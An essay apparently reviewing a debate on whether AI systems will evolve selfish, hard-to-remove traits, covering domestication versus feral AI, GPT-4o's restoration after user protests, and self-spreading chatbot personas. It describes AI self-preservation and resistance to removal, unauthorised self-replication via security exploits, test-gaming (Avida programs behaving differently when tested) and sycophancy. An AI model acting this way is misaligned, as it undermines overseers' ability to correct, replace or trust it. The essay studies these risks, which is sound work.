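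By one criterion, a population is domesticated if people decide which animals reproduce, and feral if the animals regain that control. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard cats as only partly domesticated. AI models are domesticated by this standard. OpenAI's developers decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 competing with other models and copying itself.

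Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI weapons for their deadliness while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

Hendrycks anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection but set it aside because competition often leaves developers little real choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many more uses and its developers understand less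 about how it works, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

The comparison with aviation works best for faults that customers can see. Plane crashes make the news, but a business may not discover how dependent it is on a piece of software until it tries to replace it. Even a business that notices may keep the software because switching costs too much. Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good answer to the fear that markets will produce power-seeking AI systems, but a weaker one to the claim that hard-to-remove systems will accumulate.

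Domestication may also leave older traits in place. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, Boudry (2025) notes that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding, an instinct they inherited from wild ancestors. AI models have no such ancestors, but they learn from the writing of people, who share that instinct, so developers may have to remove something similar from the models.

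### When selfish traits would evolve

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that go feral. They would expect selfish traits to evolve if

- AI systems copied themselves without human supervision;
- the copies differed in ways that they passed on;
- they competed for resources such as computing time and money; and
- this continued for many generations.

Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But that would not necessarily end selection, because plans that led to more copies would still become more common.

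Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But they are less confident that breeders will stay in control. Boudry quotes their objections and replies to them in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

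One objection is that AI has too many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose files are public, and online platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single selfish type. That is reasonable if their aims differ, but platforms that all compete for attention select for much the same thing.

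Müller and colleagues argue that breeding cows for milk does not make them harder to control, whereas breeding AI for intelligence could remove the advantage that lets people control it. Boudry points out that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. However, these programs calculate only what happens on the board.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. It selects an agent from an archive, has a language model create a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents have descendants. He is right that this is still breeding, but the system automates variation and inheritance, so people control its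 evolution mainly through their choice of tests.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes for thousands of years. He adds that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

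Charles Ofria's experiment with Avida suggests that judging systems by their outward behaviour is a more serious problem than Boudry allows. Ofria was in effect a breeder, and his programs evolved to look slow only when he tested them. Unlike AI models, Avida's programs copied themselves automatically. But a developer who tests many candidate models and builds on those that pass is also selecting for good test results, however a model achieves them. Boudry's point about deployed models does not cover this earlier selection.

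If AI systems escaped human control, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees, but expects a long arms race in which neither side wins permanently, as with computer viruses. Both Boudry and Müller's group want to prevent the release of self-replicating AI.

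### A model that its users brought back

OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how selection can work through people's attachment to a model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT, saying only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but the withdrawal went ahead.

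The protests therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. This fits Hendrycks's argument, because a trait that made people fond of the model also made it harder to remove. But it does not show that the model behaved in a survival-oriented way. GPT-4o was already warm towards its users before OpenAI tried to withdraw it, and users could defend it without the model responding to the threat.

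OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of later models. If so, the trait outlasted the model. But developers were selecting too, and they sometimes favoured different things from users. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it blamed the problem partly on training that used people's ratings of answers.

Researchers would need evidence from more than one model to tell whether users' attachment generally helps AI systems last. As each model's successor appeared, they could record how many people used the older model, how much it cost to run and how attached its users were. If attachment predicted longer service among models with similar usage and costs, selection could favour it.

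### Personas that users copy by hand

In a 2025 report on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez described chatbot personas being copied without any company arranging it. The personas, most of them running on GPT-4o, claimed to have awakened and often talked about spirals and recursion. Users posted texts online on the personas' behalf. Lopez, who compared the personas to parasites, called some of these texts "seeds" and "spores". They were meant to revive a persona in a new conversation or bring out a similar one in someone else's chatbot.

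Lopez found her cases by reading public accounts, mainly on Reddit. These accounts can show that the texts exist and resemble one another, but not how common the personas are or how often the texts work. Her method would also miss personas whose users posted nothing, so personas that spread would be overrepresented. Because the posts omit most of the private conversations, they often cannot show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested writing a seed.

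At least four explanations fit what she saw:

- The texts are replicators. They bring out a persona that writes more such texts, and users post them.
- GPT-4o tends to produce this persona whenever a conversation turns to consciousness or mysticism, so similar personas appear independently.
- Users have developed a shared style of writing and steer their chatbots towards it.
- The chatbots are trying to preserve their personas.

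Researchers could separate these explanations by starting many new conversations, half with a seed and half with an ordinary question about consciousness. If the persona appears equally often in both, the seeds have little effect. Researchers could also use scripted users who never encourage the persona, to measure how much its appearance depends on users steering the chatbot towards it. To test for a motive, they could tell the chatbot either that the persona is about to be lost or that a backup already exists. A chatbot trying to preserve the persona should propose more seeds when told it is about to be lost.

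Even a seed that works may not spread. Suppose 500 people see a post, 2 per cent of them try the seed, half of those get the persona, and one in ten of those users posts a new seed. Each post then leads to 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 new posts on average, and the chain dies out. The chain can keep growing only if this average is above 1.

The personas are also a difficult case for the domestication argument. Users copy them, so they are not feral in the way that a self-copying program would be. But Boudry and Friederich say that when people copy ideas without much reflection, those ideas evolve more or less blindly and can work against people's interests. A user who posts a seed to rescue a companion may be copying in this unreflective way. If Lopez's account is right, these personas evolve more blindly than the models that produce them.

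### What would decide the matter

The disagreement depends on three quantities: how faithfully systems pass on their traits, how much copying escapes deliberate choice, and whether the traits that help a system last are also the ones that people want. A formula from animal breeding shows how they fit together. The change in a trait's average over one generation is

change = h² × S,

where S is how far the animals that breed differ from the population's average, and h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit. For AI systems, S can be split into two parts:

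change = h² × [(1 − u) × D + u × E].

Here u is the share of copying that happens without deliberate choice, D is how far the systems people choose to copy differ from the average, and E is the same difference for systems copied in other ways.

Suppose the trait is resistance to removal. People choose systems that score 2 points below the average, so D = −2, while uncontrolled copying favours systems that score 3 points above it, so E = 3. Half of any difference carries over to the next generation, so h² = 0.5.

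| Share of copying that escapes choice (u) | Change in resistance per generation |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 |
| 10% | −0.75 |
| 40% | 0 |
| 60% | +0.5 |

With these figures, domestication works as long as less than 40 per cent of copying happens without deliberate choice. But if people prefer systems that happen to be hard to remove, D is positive and resistance to removal rises even when people control every copy. Boudry and Friederich's argument is mainly about u, while the examples of GPT-4o and the integrated business systems raise doubts about D.

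Computers copy a model's files as exactly as they copy other software, so variation has to come from further training or redesign. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could also pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design rather than through random mutations. Inheritance through text, as in Lopez's personas, should be easier to measure. A researcher could plant ten arbitrary details in a seed, ask the resulting persona to write a new seed, repeat the process for five rounds, and count how many details remain.

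Some recent experiments suggest how AI systems might come to be copied without anyone deciding to copy them. Müller and colleagues cite two studies. In Pan and colleagues (2025), AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting. In Air and colleagues (2026), language models exploited security flaws in other machines to make unauthorised copies of themselves. These results show that some systems can copy themselves, but they do not measure what share of real-world copying is outside people's control. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes a move to an ecosystem possible.

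Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing how well the whole system around a model can evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.

Businesses' records could show whether the AI systems they keep longest are also the most useful. Researchers could ask staff to compare the work of an installed AI system with that of a possible replacement, without telling them which is which, and then record how long the business keeps the installed system. If equally useful systems stayed longer when they were harder to remove, competition would be selecting for persistence, even without any AI system copying itself.
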